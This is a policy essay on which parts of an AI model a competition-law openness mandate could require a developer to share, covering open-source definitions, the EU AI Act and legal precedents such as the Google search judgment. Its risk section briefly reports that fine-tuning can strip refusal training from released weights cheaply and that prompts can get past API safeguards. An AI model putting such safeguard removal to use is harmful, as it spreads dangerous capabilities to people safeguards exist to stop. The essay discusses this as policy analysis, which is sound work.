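# Which parts of an AI model an openness mandate would cover: weights, data, code or running access

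## The parts of an AI model and what a mandate could open

An openness mandate is a legal order or rule that makes a developer share part of its AI model with rivals or the public. Competition authorities, courts and legislatures have reason to consider such mandates because a few suppliers tend to dominate the market for the most capable models. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, traced this to costs. Training a leading model takes an enormous sum up front, while serving another customer costs very little, so the biggest supplier has the lowest average cost. Newcomers also struggle to get enough data, computing power and skilled staff.

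A mandate could open up such a market in several ways, because a model has several separable parts, or artifacts. A developer could sell rivals the use of the running model, let them train it further on the developer's servers, or publish its weights (the numbers that training produces), its training data or its code. Each option would help different companies, and some would give many more people access to dangerous abilities than others would.

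### How a large model is made and served

Apertus, a family of language models from Swiss public research institutions, is a convenient example of the process because its developers published nearly everything that most companies keep private.

To build a model, developers and their contractors first assemble a training dataset. They gather text, images and audio, much of it from the web, filter out junk and harmful material, and remove duplicates. The dataset for the first Apertus models contained 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in more than 1,000 languages, according to *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026). Ownership is harder to sort out for the dataset than for anything produced later. The developer holds the cleaned copy, but publishers, social media platforms and data vendors may own the material in it and license it on conditions, as Nobel, Rozenshtein and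 Sharma point out in *Untangling AI Openness*. A developer required to publish its dataset might therefore not have the right to do so.

The developer's engineers also write training code, the software that feeds in the data and adjusts the model. They keep a recipe, which consists of the settings for a particular run, the proportions of each kind of data, and the order of the stages. The developer has some of this in files, and its staff know the rest from memory.

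The next step is the training run. In pre-training, its long first stage, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and the software measures the error and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to make the next prediction slightly better. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which some developers own and others rent. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

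Training a model produces a file of weights. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each (a common format) and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Weights are extremely expensive to make but cost almost nothing to copy, which causes much of the difficulty with mandates.

Pre-training yields a base model, which continues text well but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, staff make it more useful by training it on example conversations, then rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. They also teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Every round produces a new set of weights, along with artifacts such as the example conversations and the records of which answers graders preferred. The Apertus team released both. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another full release, with a separate copy of the weights for each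 of six stages. An order to hand over "the weights" would therefore be ambiguous. A company that wants to adapt a model may prefer the base weights, which usually come without the refusal training.

Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs. Inference code loads the weights onto chips, passes the user's input through them and returns the result. The operator usually adds standing instructions that the user doesn't see, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and checks on who holds an account. The operator may be the developer or a hosting company such as Amazon, through its Bedrock service. Customers reach the model through a chat application or an API, which lets their own software send inputs and receive outputs while the weights stay on the operator's servers.

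A running service also generates records of how people use it. These help a developer improve its next model, but developers of open models generally don't get them, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues noted in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). A customer can also train a rival model on the service's outputs, which is called distillation, and so copy part of what the original model learned without access to its weights. This can take little data. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one.

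Nobel and colleagues count computing power and human labour among the eight components of an AI system. An order to share files would not supply either, because neither is an artifact.

### Which artifact, to whom, on what terms

The drafters of a mandate have to decide which artifact the developer shares, who receives it, and on what terms. Kapoor and colleagues similarly described voluntary releases by who may have each asset, for what purposes, and how access changes over time. Under a mandate, the drafters also have to address price.

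Bengio and colleagues rank levels of access to a model from least to most open. At the first level, the public can't use the model at all. The next levels are a chat application, API access, fine-tuning through the API, downloadable weights, and finally weights, data and code together, with or without restrictions on use. Someone drafting a mandate need not follow this order. For example, a court could order a developer to disclose its dataset but let it keep the weights secret.

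Recipients can be everyone, a list of named rivals, or people who pass some check. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, reported to the President on models with widely available weights. The report's *Background* chapter describes giving weights to vetted researchers but not the general public, and staged release, in which more people get access as risks become clearer.

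Terms cover price, duration and permitted uses. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to negotiate separately. The Apertus team requires people to accept a use policy before they download the model. *AI Neutrality* (2026) proposes a different kind of mandate, which would require a dominant provider to serve its business customers neutrally, including those that have begun to compete with it.

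These choices depend on one another, because what a developer shares determines which restrictions it can enforce. A developer that runs the model itself can enforce a twelve-month limit or a ban on some use by closing the user's account. If it hands over the weights, one careless recipient can let them spread to people who ignore the restrictions. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers in early 2023, and within weeks the weights were circulating online. Licence terms still bind a large company, which Meta could identify and sue, but an anonymous user can ignore them. So a drafter can use the terms of a weights release to shape competition among established firms, but should expect them to do much less to prevent misuse.

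### Who gains, and when

At least four kinds of company might gain from a mandate, and they want different things, so "competition" is too vague a word for comparing these options.

Application makers build products, such as a legal research tool or a customer service agent, on someone else's model. API access usually gives them what they need, but they worry that the supplier may start selling a similar product and cut them off. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research* chapter raises this danger and suggests that open weights could reduce it, partly by making it cheaper to switch.

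Hosting companies run models on their own or rented chips and sell inference. They need the weights, working inference code and a licence that permits commercial service. API access is almost useless to them. Once several hosting companies have the same weights, they can compete on price and speed.

Companies that adapt models train them further for a language, a profession or a client's private records. Fine-tuning on the developer's servers, within the limits the developer sets, may be enough. With the weights, they can make deeper changes and keep the client's data in house. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), from the European think tank CERRE, observes that many developers already start from open-weight models and so avoid the huge cost of building a new one.

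Rivals that train frontier models are the hardest to help. NTIA's staff thought open weights were unlikely to change much at that level because training frontier models takes so much computing power and other resources. A frontier rival might learn more from training code and recipes. It could also use distillation, training its own model to imitate a competitor's, but that requires a stronger model to imitate, so it is more useful for catching up than for getting ahead.

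The distinction matters when officials praise openness in general terms. Gail Slater, the US Justice Department's antitrust chief, told a conference in September 2025 that building on open models removes a significant barrier for startups, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025). She was talking about startups that build products on top of a model. She may well be right, but that does little to reassure an authority concerned that only a handful of companies can train the models.

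In all four cases, an artifact helps a company only if that artifact was what the company lacked. A startup with good engineers and no chips couldn't train a frontier model even if it had the full dataset and training code of one. *Puro-2B* (2026), an account of training a small model for under $5,090, criticizes fully open projects on these grounds, because anyone may rerun their pipelines in principle but few small research groups can afford to. Apertus, for example, has public training code, but its original training run took place on a national supercomputer.

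Access to a model's weights spares some companies the cost of training, because somebody has already paid for the computing. Kapoor and colleagues calculated that training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million chip-hours, or about $6 million at February 2024 rental prices. A company that downloads Llama 2 still needs chips to run it. If only a few cloud companies can supply those chips, Nobel and colleagues argue, the closed computing layer still constrains the open model that runs on it.

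The condition also means that forced disclosure of training methods could help other very large companies first. A company with plenty of chips and data might gain a great deal from a rival's methods but nothing from its weights. NTIA's staff saw a related risk that open weights might create the appearance of many players while a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and talent.

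### How far a dangerous ability spreads

Some models have hazardous capabilities, meaning they could seriously help someone cause mass harm, mainly through biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks. How far a mandate would spread these capabilities depends on who gains them, whether safeguards survive, whether anyone can withdraw access, and what else a user would need to cause harm.

Published weights are available to everyone, but fewer people gain from them in practice. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that serving and modifying the largest open-weight models takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases such models, co-wrote the framework, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because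 the framework also notes that one group can strip a model's protections and pass the altered copy to many others, who then don't need the expertise to modify it themselves.

Some safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and account checks, run on the operator's machines, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Refusal training is in the weights themselves, but further training can remove it. NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter cites researchers who did this to a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 while keeping its performance. People also find prompts that get past the protections on API models, and some have used hosted fine-tuning to weaken them. With an API, though, the operator can see the attempt, screen the data that customers send in, and respond.

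An operator can also close an account, repair a fault for every customer at once, or retire the model. Nobody can do that with weights in circulation. Hosting sites can take down their copies, but the French company Mistral AI once released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central party that could remove the copies. Very large models are somewhat easier to control because, as NTIA observed, people are more likely to run them in commercial data centres, where legal demands have some effect.

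The last consideration is what else the user needs, which mirrors the condition for competitive benefit. A model spreads a danger only to people who already have everything else they need to cause the harm. For a biological weapon, design information may not be the highest barrier, since producing the agent still takes skill, materials and laboratory equipment. A cyberattack has fewer such hurdles, so the same release could matter more there. NTIA's staff wrote in 2024 that no existing model offered more help with biological weapons than the open internet did. That judgement is now dated, as Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices.

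### Marginal risk

People may already be able to do what an artifact would let them do, so assessing a release also depends on its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. This idea took its present form in 2024, in work by Kapoor and colleagues and in the NTIA report that followed.

Kapoor and colleagues divided the assessment into six steps. The analyst identifies a specific threat and who would carry it out, establishes how large that risk is without open models, and looks at existing defences. The analyst then asks what open models add, how easily defenders could respond, and which assumptions the answer rests on. The team checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show an increase in risk by itself.

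They also applied the method to two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for software that searches automatically for security flaws, since attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these far easier to produce, victims had already suffered, and the models ran on a laptop or phone. They made the cybersecurity judgment in early 2024, when they knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues could cite AI agents that find previously unknown flaws. The method still applies, but anyone using it has to reassess the risk with current evidence.

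In NTIA's version, a risk counts as marginal if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. NTIA applies the same test to benefits. On this basis, its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* chapter opposed restricting open weights and favoured continued monitoring.

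One weakness of the approach is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. NTIA's staff partly anticipated this when they warned that one unsafe model does not justify distributing another. If ten successive releases each raise some risk by 10%, each increase looks modest, but the risk ends up about 2.6 times its original level. Bengio and colleagues make the same point without a numerical example. Evidence is also limited, because researchers mostly study models that have already been released and can say little about one that hasn't. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the added risk of open-weight over closed models as unclear.

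How much risk an open-weight release adds depends on which models people can already get. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk. The release let people download an ability that OpenAI had kept behind its own filters. But two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, did about as well on the test, so anyone who wanted that much help could already get it. On this measure the release added little risk, though it would have added a lot if those two models had not been available.

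OpenAI chose which model to release and when, but a mandate will often target a dominant developer, whose best model is probably ahead of any open one. An order to publish that model's weights would make new capabilities openly available, along with any risks they carry. An order that only cut the price of API access would add far less, since paying customers can already use the model. If the regulator waited until open models had caught up, publication would add little risk, but rivals would have little reason to want the weights.

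## What "open" means in the Open Source AI Definition and in law

A legislature could order a dominant developer to make its model "open source" without listing the files it must release. For ordinary software, that wording would be fairly clear, because programmers have long agreed that an open source program comes with its source code and a licence to use, change and redistribute it. But a language model has no single file equivalent to source code, and experts in software licensing disagree about what should take its place.

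### What the Open Source AI Definition requires

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, has maintained the standard definition of open source software since the late 1990s. In October 2024 it released version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID). *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024) reports that at least 20 organisations endorsed it within weeks, including Suse, Mozilla and the Eclipse Foundation.

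The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition starts from four freedoms. Anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes. The model must therefore be available to everyone and for any use. A developer that gave its weights only to named rivals, or that banned military uses, would not meet the definition.

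OSI borrowed a test from its software definition, the "preferred form" for making modifications, to decide what the developer must share. The preferred form is whatever a programmer would want to have before changing the program. Under this test, a software company can't share only the compiled version, which a computer can run but a person can hardly edit. For a machine-learning system, the preferred form has three elements.

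- **Data information** is a description detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". It has to cover all the training data, including any that the developer can't share: where the data came from, how the developer obtained and selected it, and how the developer labelled, processed and filtered it. The developer must also list all the publicly available data and all the data that others can get from third parties, with directions for finding both, even if the third party charges a fee.
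- **Code** means the complete source code for training and running the system, under a licence that OSI has approved. This includes the code that filtered the data, the training code with its settings, the code for testing, the inference code and the model's architecture. Much of a developer's recipe would become public this way.
- **Parameters** are the weights and other configuration settings, under terms that OSI has approved. OSI wrote "terms" instead of "licences" because nobody yet knows whether copyright protects weights.

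The definition does not require developers to release checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. The clause on code introduces its examples with "if used, this must include", but the clause on parameters uses only "this might include" for checkpoints and the final optimizer state, which training software needs to resume a run. A developer could therefore argue that it must release only the finished assistant and can withhold the base model.

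A developer that calls its release "open source weights" must still provide the data information and the code that produced those weights. The term therefore covers much more than "open weights", though the two phrases look interchangeable.

### The dispute over training data

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had legal reasons for leaving out the data itself. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* points out that laws permitting a company to train on copyrighted text often don't let the company republish that text. Privacy law restricts the sharing of medical records, and many Indigenous communities control their knowledge under rules that don't fit open licences. The meaning of "public domain" also varies by country, so a developer confident of its own right to use a dataset may be unable to promise the same right to a user abroad. OSI argues that if open source AI had to rely on open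 data, it would occupy a tiny niche while proprietary developers continued to train on everything else.

There was also a practical reason. People who want to change a model's behavior usually train its existing weights further on new data. When OSI's volunteers assessed which components people need to modify a system, they ranked the training and data-processing code above the training data.

OSI sorts data into four classes. The developer must share data that anyone may copy and redistribute. It must explain where to get public data that others may not be free to redistribute, and where to get data that a third party supplies. It must describe data that nobody can share, such as patient records, in enough detail that a hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

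The rule for the first class is awkward because it appears in OSI's answers but not in the definition. The definition requires a list of public data but doesn't require the developer to supply a copy of the data. Yet OSI's answers also count "all legally shareable data" as part of the preferred form, and Hinds, explaining the drafting process in The New Stack's *The Open Source AI Definition* (2024), included the data itself unless sharing it would be illegal. Nobel and colleagues go further, with a table that lists training data under a permissive licence as a requirement of the definition. In a lawsuit, the developer would cite the definition's text against a rival relying on OSI's explanations of it.

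Critics think any definition that doesn't require the data is a mistake. Writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity, Kühn (2024) argued in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* that the public can't reproduce the scientific process behind a model unless developers disclose their training sets. Kühn blamed the omission on OSI's refusal to publish a definition that no existing system could meet, which in effect let the companies already in the market set the standard. The Free Software Foundation, whose principles the four freedoms come from, is also stricter. It holds that an application isn't free unless all its training data and the related scripts respect the same freedoms (quoted in FOSS Force, 2025). Kooyman, presenting the foundation's work at the FOSDEM conference, added that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch.

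Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used Linux system, nearly voted on a proposal to keep models out of its main software archive unless they came with their original training data (Debian, *General Resolution*, 2025). The proposer withdrew it in May, explaining in Debian's *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) that the community was not ready to vote.

The critics' strongest argument concerns the freedom to study. If a model treats one group of people worse than another, a description of the dataset won't show which documents caused this. A contributor to *Training data access*, a discussion on OSI's forum, argued that researchers need to see the original data to analyse bias efficiently, but don't need the right to redistribute it. That partly answers the copyright objection, since a developer might be able to let researchers inspect a dataset that it couldn't lawfully publish, but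 it helps much less with patient records.

OSI's defenders reply that almost no models would meet a stricter rule. Another contributor to *Training data access* doubted that anyone could train a capable language model entirely on data under free licences, so only toy examples and research models would qualify. This argument has weakened somewhat now that researchers have assembled Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. Nobel and colleagues, however, think it unclear whether such projects can compete with the most advanced models.

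Some defenders also compared training data to the proprietary system libraries that open source programs have always been allowed to run on. *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data* has a good answer. A user can run the text editor Emacs on Apple's closed operating system and still check what Emacs does, whereas a model's training data determines its outputs. As a compromise, *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI* proposes requiring the datasets but accepting, at least for a transitional period, "open access" data whose licences fall short of full freedom.

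The two camps disagree less than their tone suggests. The foundation concedes that using a model trained on private medical records may be ethically excusable, though it would still call the model nonfree, FOSS Force reported. A reply on OSI's behalf in *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition* pointed to this concession and noted that both organisations agree training data isn't source code in the usual sense. Kühn admitted not knowing where the line should fall and guessed that finding it would take at least a decade.

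The remaining difference may be tolerable for a voluntary label, but under a mandate it determines whether the developer has to hand over a dataset. OSI seems right about adaptation, because companies routinely adapt models whose data they have never seen. Its phrase "substantially equivalent system" is harder to defend, because no description of private data lets an outsider rebuild the model. The hospital in OSI's example would get a similar model trained on different patients, and it couldn't check whether the original developer had described the original data accurately.

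### Grading openness instead

A pass-or-fail definition leads to disputes like this, so other writers grade releases by how open they are. The Model Openness Framework, by Matt White and colleagues, has three classes. The lowest, Open Model, requires the architecture, the final weights and documentation such as a model card. Open Tooling adds the code for training, testing and running the model. Open Science, the highest, adds the training datasets, the code used to prepare them and intermediate checkpoints.

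A release can satisfy the OSAID and still miss the framework's highest class, because the OSAID requires only a description of the data. The framework is useful to a drafter mainly as a checklist. An order that named a class or listed its components would leave little doubt about whether it covered checkpoints. But each class builds on the one below it, and a mandate may not follow that order. If a court made a developer publish its dataset but let it withhold its weights, the release would not qualify for even the lowest class.

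Nobel and colleagues' "differential openness" assesses each component of an AI system separately instead of placing the whole system on a single scale. It covers eight components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the operator's standing instructions), operational controls and records, applications, and human labour. Each has its own range from closed to open. Weights, for instance, can stay entirely private, go to selected research institutes, or be released under a restrictive or permissive licence. A company can open one component and keep another closed, as Anthropic does by publishing the system prompts for its Claude models but not the weights.

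Opening one component also changes how useful the others are. An open source chat application that depends on a closed API is subject to whatever limits the API's operator sets. If cloud services work well together, published weights become more useful because more people can realistically run them. Governments can also affect a component's usefulness without changing the model. For example, when the United States restricts exports of advanced chips, freely downloadable weights become much less useful to a foreign company that can't buy the hardware.

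Nobel and colleagues concede that nobody can reliably predict these interactions when different companies control different components and react to one another. Apple, for example, tuned its devices to run Stable Diffusion, an open image model, and so used somebody else's openness to make its own closed hardware more attractive. Nobel and colleagues sensibly advise policymakers to expect surprises and revise their choices, but a regulator can't reverse a decision to publish weights. The scheme also gives no threshold at which a system counts as open, so a statute couldn't simply adopt it as a definition.

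### Two legal definitions

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts developers of open models from some duties but does not require openness. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. Article 53 removes both duties if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage.

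The exemption requires neither training code nor a dataset, and Nobel and colleagues object that it favours models under vaguely defined licences whose developers keep critical elements private. They are right that it requires less than the OSAID, but developers of open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, and a model that poses what the Act calls systemic risk loses the exemption. The European Commission also narrowed the definition of a qualifying licence in guidance from July 2025, which excludes licences that permit only research or that restrict companies above a certain number of users.

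In the United States, the policy writer Dean Ball drafted a bill with finer distinctions. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) defines four "distribution modes". An open-weights release makes the parameters available for download. An open-source release makes the parameters, associated code and training data available for download under a commonly recognised open source licence. Hosted inference serves the model through an API or a user interface, and on-device distribution puts it on the user's machine.

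Ball's open-source release is stricter than OSI's definition because it includes the training data. Ball's open-weights release has no licence condition, which makes it looser than anything OSI would accept. On-device distribution is a useful addition, because a company can ship a model inside a phone without giving the owner any practical or legal way to copy or change it. Hosted fine-tuning has no category of its own. Under the draft, a customer who directs the fine-tuning becomes the developer of the resulting model, even if the weights never leave the original company's servers.

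The draft would use these categories in lawsuits over harm. Under the draft, a court should consider how the developer distributed the model and whether anyone had "material control", meaning the technical ability and legal authority to direct the system in the situation that caused the harm. Neither fact would create a presumption for or against liability. The draft would not require developers to choose a more open mode, but a mandate could borrow its terms, which distinguish between different things that "open" can mean.

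### Three releases put to the test

DeepSeek's R1 is a typical open-weight model. DeepSeek published the weights and inference code under permissive licences but kept the training data and training code private. Ai2, an American nonprofit research institute, also publishes the training data and training code for its OLMo models. Meta releases the weights of its Llama models without the training data or training code. Its licence requires very large companies to negotiate separately, and its policy forbids certain uses.

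| Release | OSAID 1.0 | EU AI Act exemption | Ball's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Fails: no training code or full data information | Can qualify, unless it poses systemic risk | Open-weights release |
| OLMo | Passed OSI's trial | Can qualify, unless it poses systemic risk | Open-source release, if the data licence counts |
| Llama | Fails on both contents and licence | Unlikely to qualify, because of the user threshold | Open-weights release |

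OSI tested models itself while drafting the definition. OLMo, Pythia, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms, so the licence can decide the result even when the files are available.

The OSI definition and European law differ most on DeepSeek's R1. A company could download the model, adapt it and sell the result, and European law could treat it as open source, yet it fails two of OSI's three elements. The missing pieces matter much more to anyone who wants to learn how DeepSeek made the model than to a hosting company, which has little need for them.

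Even the fully open releases could be challenged. Ai2 licenses OLMo's dataset as a collection, but that licence can't grant rights in every web page in the dataset. A court applying Ball's wording would have to decide whether a licence on the collection is enough. A strict reader could also object that Apertus's use policy conflicts with the freedom to use a system for any purpose without asking permission.

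Free software advocates reject even well-meant restrictions on use, such as Llama's policy against harmful uses. In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation's licensing manager called "Responsible AI" licences, which forbid uses such as surveillance and crime prediction, nonfree and unethical, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses are Unethical and Nonfree*. OSI's four freedoms also rule out such restrictions.

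### What an "open source" mandate would compel

If a statute ordered a dominant developer to make its model open source and named the OSAID as the standard, the developer would have to publish the model's final weights, inference code, training code and settings, data-filtering code, and a complete account of its data. It would also have to let everyone use them for any purpose. A regulator could not limit the release to vetted companies or forbid dangerous uses, because either condition would contradict the standard.

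The developer would not have to supply a running service or records of how people use the model, since the definition mentions neither. Under the text, the developer could also withhold its checkpoints and probably the dataset.

Developers might resist the data description most. Mistral AI declined to give details of the training data for one of its open-weight models because the field was so competitive, but OSI's grounds for withholding information don't include commercial secrecy. A complete list of sources would also help copyright owners decide whom to sue. Nobel and colleagues describe this legal risk as a penalty that transparent projects already face, and a mandate would extend it to companies that never chose to be transparent.

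If the statute said "open source" without naming a standard, the parties would first have to dispute what the phrase meant. *OSI AI* (2024) argues that the controversy over training data had already disproved any claim of consensus, and that OSI can't create a single meaning by announcing one. As Kühn noted, OSI doesn't hold a trademark on the phrase, so it can't stop Meta from applying it to Llama. According to Nobel and colleagues, the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan treats "open source" and "open weight" as equivalent. A developer could cite that plan to justify publishing only the weights and whatever code people need to run them.

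An order that named the OSAID would remove that argument but leave several others. The definition can apply to a whole system, a model or a set of weights. If the order covers the system, "the complete source code used to train and run" it might include the filters and monitoring software around the commercial service, which can stay private if the order covers only the model. Developers also use smaller models to choose their training data. The definition requires the filtering code but doesn't specify whether developers must also release those models' weights.

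OSI reviews legal documents, not individual AI systems, so someone else has to decide whether the data information is good enough. The direct test would be for a skilled person to build an equivalent model, but few could afford to do that for a frontier model. Even a failed attempt might prove little, because developers struggle to replicate their own training runs, as OSI acknowledges.

The choice of licence could undo some of the competitive benefit. The OSAID allows "copyleft" terms, which require anyone who releases a modified version to do so under the same terms. Activists invented copyleft to keep software free. A dominant developer ordered to publish its model might choose it because a rival that spent heavily on improving the model and then distributed it would have to let everyone, including the dominant developer, use the improvements.

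A mandate could apply to a model trained years earlier on material that the developer has no right to pass on, and the developer would face penalties for failing to comply. The OSAID's drafters did not have to solve this problem, because a developer that wants the label can choose its data and contracts with publication in mind, and loses only the label if it falls short. A mandate's drafter can avoid many of these disputes by listing the files the developer must provide, the version of the model they belong to and the licence that goes with them, with a separate rule for material that other people own.

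## What courts and regulators have already ordered firms to share

Competition authorities have mostly ordered dominant firms to share data, technical specifications or the use of a running service, and let them keep the code and methods behind their products. One exception is a 1956 decree that made the Bell telephone system license its patents. Some recent orders involve AI companies, because a chatbot that searches the web competes with a search engine. None of the leading US and EU orders requires a developer to release a model's weights, though a lesser-known order elsewhere might. The most detailed American order explicitly excludes finished language models.

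### Microsoft's specifications and its source code

In March 2004 the European Commission, the EU's competition authority, found that Microsoft had abused its dominance in PC operating systems. Microsoft also sold server software, which offices use to share files, run printers and manage user accounts, and it withheld interface information that rivals needed to make their servers work fully with Windows PCs. The Commission fined Microsoft €497 million, partly for bundling a media player with Windows, and ordered it to disclose the interface information completely and accurately.

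The Commission distinguished a specification from its implementation. A specification describes the messages that two programs exchange and how each program must respond. The implementation is the source code that makes a program behave that way. A rival could write its own server software from the specification, so the Commission did not order Microsoft to disclose its source code. The EU's General Court (then called the Court of First Instance) upheld this part of the decision in September 2007.

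The order took years to have much effect. In 2006 the Commission imposed a further penalty of €280.5 million because the documentation was still inadequate. In 2008 it added €899 million because Microsoft had charged unreasonable prices, and the court later reduced that penalty to €860 million. Developers of Samba, free software that lets other servers share files with Windows PCs, got the documentation only in December 2007, through a foundation that paid a one-off €10,000.

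In early 2006, Microsoft offered to license some of its source code, but this did not satisfy the Commission. A large body of unexplained code can be harder to work from than a good description.

### The American search judgment

In August 2024 a US federal court found that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside search results, through exclusive agreements with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment*, issued in December 2025, requires Google to give rivals some data and sell them the use of its search engine. It does not require Google to share its algorithms or models.

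Some of the data Google must share comes from its index of the web. For each page, Google must supply an identifier, the address, a marker for duplicates, the times it first saw and last crawled the page, a spam score and a flag for the type of device. A rival therefore gets a list of pages but still has to fetch them and work out how to rank them.

Google must also share "user-side data", which it collects from people in the United States as they use the search engine. The duty covers the data behind two systems: GLUE, a statistical model of how people interact with results, and RankEmbed, a model that helps to rank them. Google must provide this data at least twice during the judgment's six-year term, after steps to protect privacy. It can charge only the marginal cost of supplying both kinds of data.

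The duty to share user-side data does not cover intellectual property or trade secrets, "such as algorithms, ranking signals, or post-trained LLMs" (large language models). Rivals can therefore get the data that went into GLUE and RankEmbed and train their own models on it, but they can't demand Google's models. This limit applies to one section of one judgment, so it doesn't rule out a court ordering a company to share a model.

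The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued with the judgment, explains why sharing data was a suitable remedy. Google's exclusive contracts brought it more queries, which helped it improve its results and attract more users. Sharing the data takes away a benefit that Google gained by breaking the law. This reasoning probably also explains why Google did not have to share its algorithms. They would be harder to treat as proceeds of the violation because they came from its engineers' own work as well as the extra data. The court also wanted evidence for each item, and it refused to order Google to share advertising data because the government had not shown how that would increase competition.

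Better data would take time to help rivals, so the court also ordered Google to syndicate its search results. A rival sends a user's query to Google through an API and gets back ranked results, which it can display as its own. It also gets help with misspelled queries, and content such as maps, images and video. For five years, Google must offer licences for this service and syndicate its text advertisements.

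The court intended syndication to be temporary. In the first year a rival can use it for at most 40% of its annual US queries, and the cap then declines so that rivals have to build their own technology. Google must charge rivals no more than it charges any other syndication customer. The government originally wanted the price set at marginal cost here too, but the court thought that such a low price would drive out other companies that sell search results. Google may prohibit scraping, and the court agreed that rivals should not train language models on the syndicated results. The judgment also excludes "synthetic" queries without defining the term, which could lead to disputes over whether it covers searches that a chatbot generates.

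The recipients are "qualified competitors". They must meet security standards, accept audits, pose no risk to US national security and show that they plan to invest and compete in search or search advertising, or against companies in those markets. They must prove this every year. Their licence forbids them to sell or pass on the data without permission.

Companies that make generative AI products can qualify if answering general questions is one of the product's main functions. Google objected that such products were outside the markets in the case. The District Court replied that chatbots had become a serious threat to search engines, and that Google should not be able to extend its dominance into the new market. The court named OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo among the companies that should have no trouble recertifying.

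The District Court provided for a committee of five outside technical experts, paid by Google, who can examine Google's source code and algorithms in confidence to check compliance. A mandate for AI could use the same arrangement and let inspectors see more than rivals receive.

Both sides have appealed. The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument by 21 October, when the US Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). Google disputes both the finding that it broke the law and the remedies, so a complete victory would end its duty to share anything. The government defends the data sharing, the syndication and the inclusion of generative AI. In its cross-appeal, it also asks for a ban on payments for default placement, which the District Court rejected because it expected a ban to harm third parties. The government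 argues that the District Court should first have decided whether competition could recover without a ban.

### The European order on search data

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law adopted in 2022, imposes ongoing duties on very large platforms that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. Article 6(11) requires a gatekeeper's search engine to share ranking, query, click and view data with other search engines on fair terms, after anonymising users' personal data. Google has had to comply since March 2024.

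Google responded by offering a dataset, but PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries* (2026), a detailed account of the Commission's reasoning, reports that the programme attracted one licensee, which took only a small sample. Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months, which removed more than 90% of distinct queries. The dataset kept common searches, but a small search engine already sees plenty of those and needs data on rare ones, such as a question about a fault in a particular model of boiler.

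On 16 July 2026, the Commission adopted a decision in case DMA.100209 specifying what Google must provide. PPC Land's account allows a comparison with the earlier dataset.

| | Google's dataset from 2024 | The Commission's 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness | Quarterly, on average 4.5 months old | Daily batches, at least seven days old |
| Test for including a query | At least 30 users typed identical text | More than 50 users have used each word, name or similar element; very long queries removed |
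| Distinct queries removed | 90–100% | 10–20% |
| Location | Country | Region, if at least 1,000 users share the same region, language and device type |
| Behaviour | Total clicks and average rank | Separate records of clicks, positions, viewing time, hovering and scrolling |
| Price | About €1.6 million to €9.9 million for a full quarter | Cost of sharing plus a capped return |
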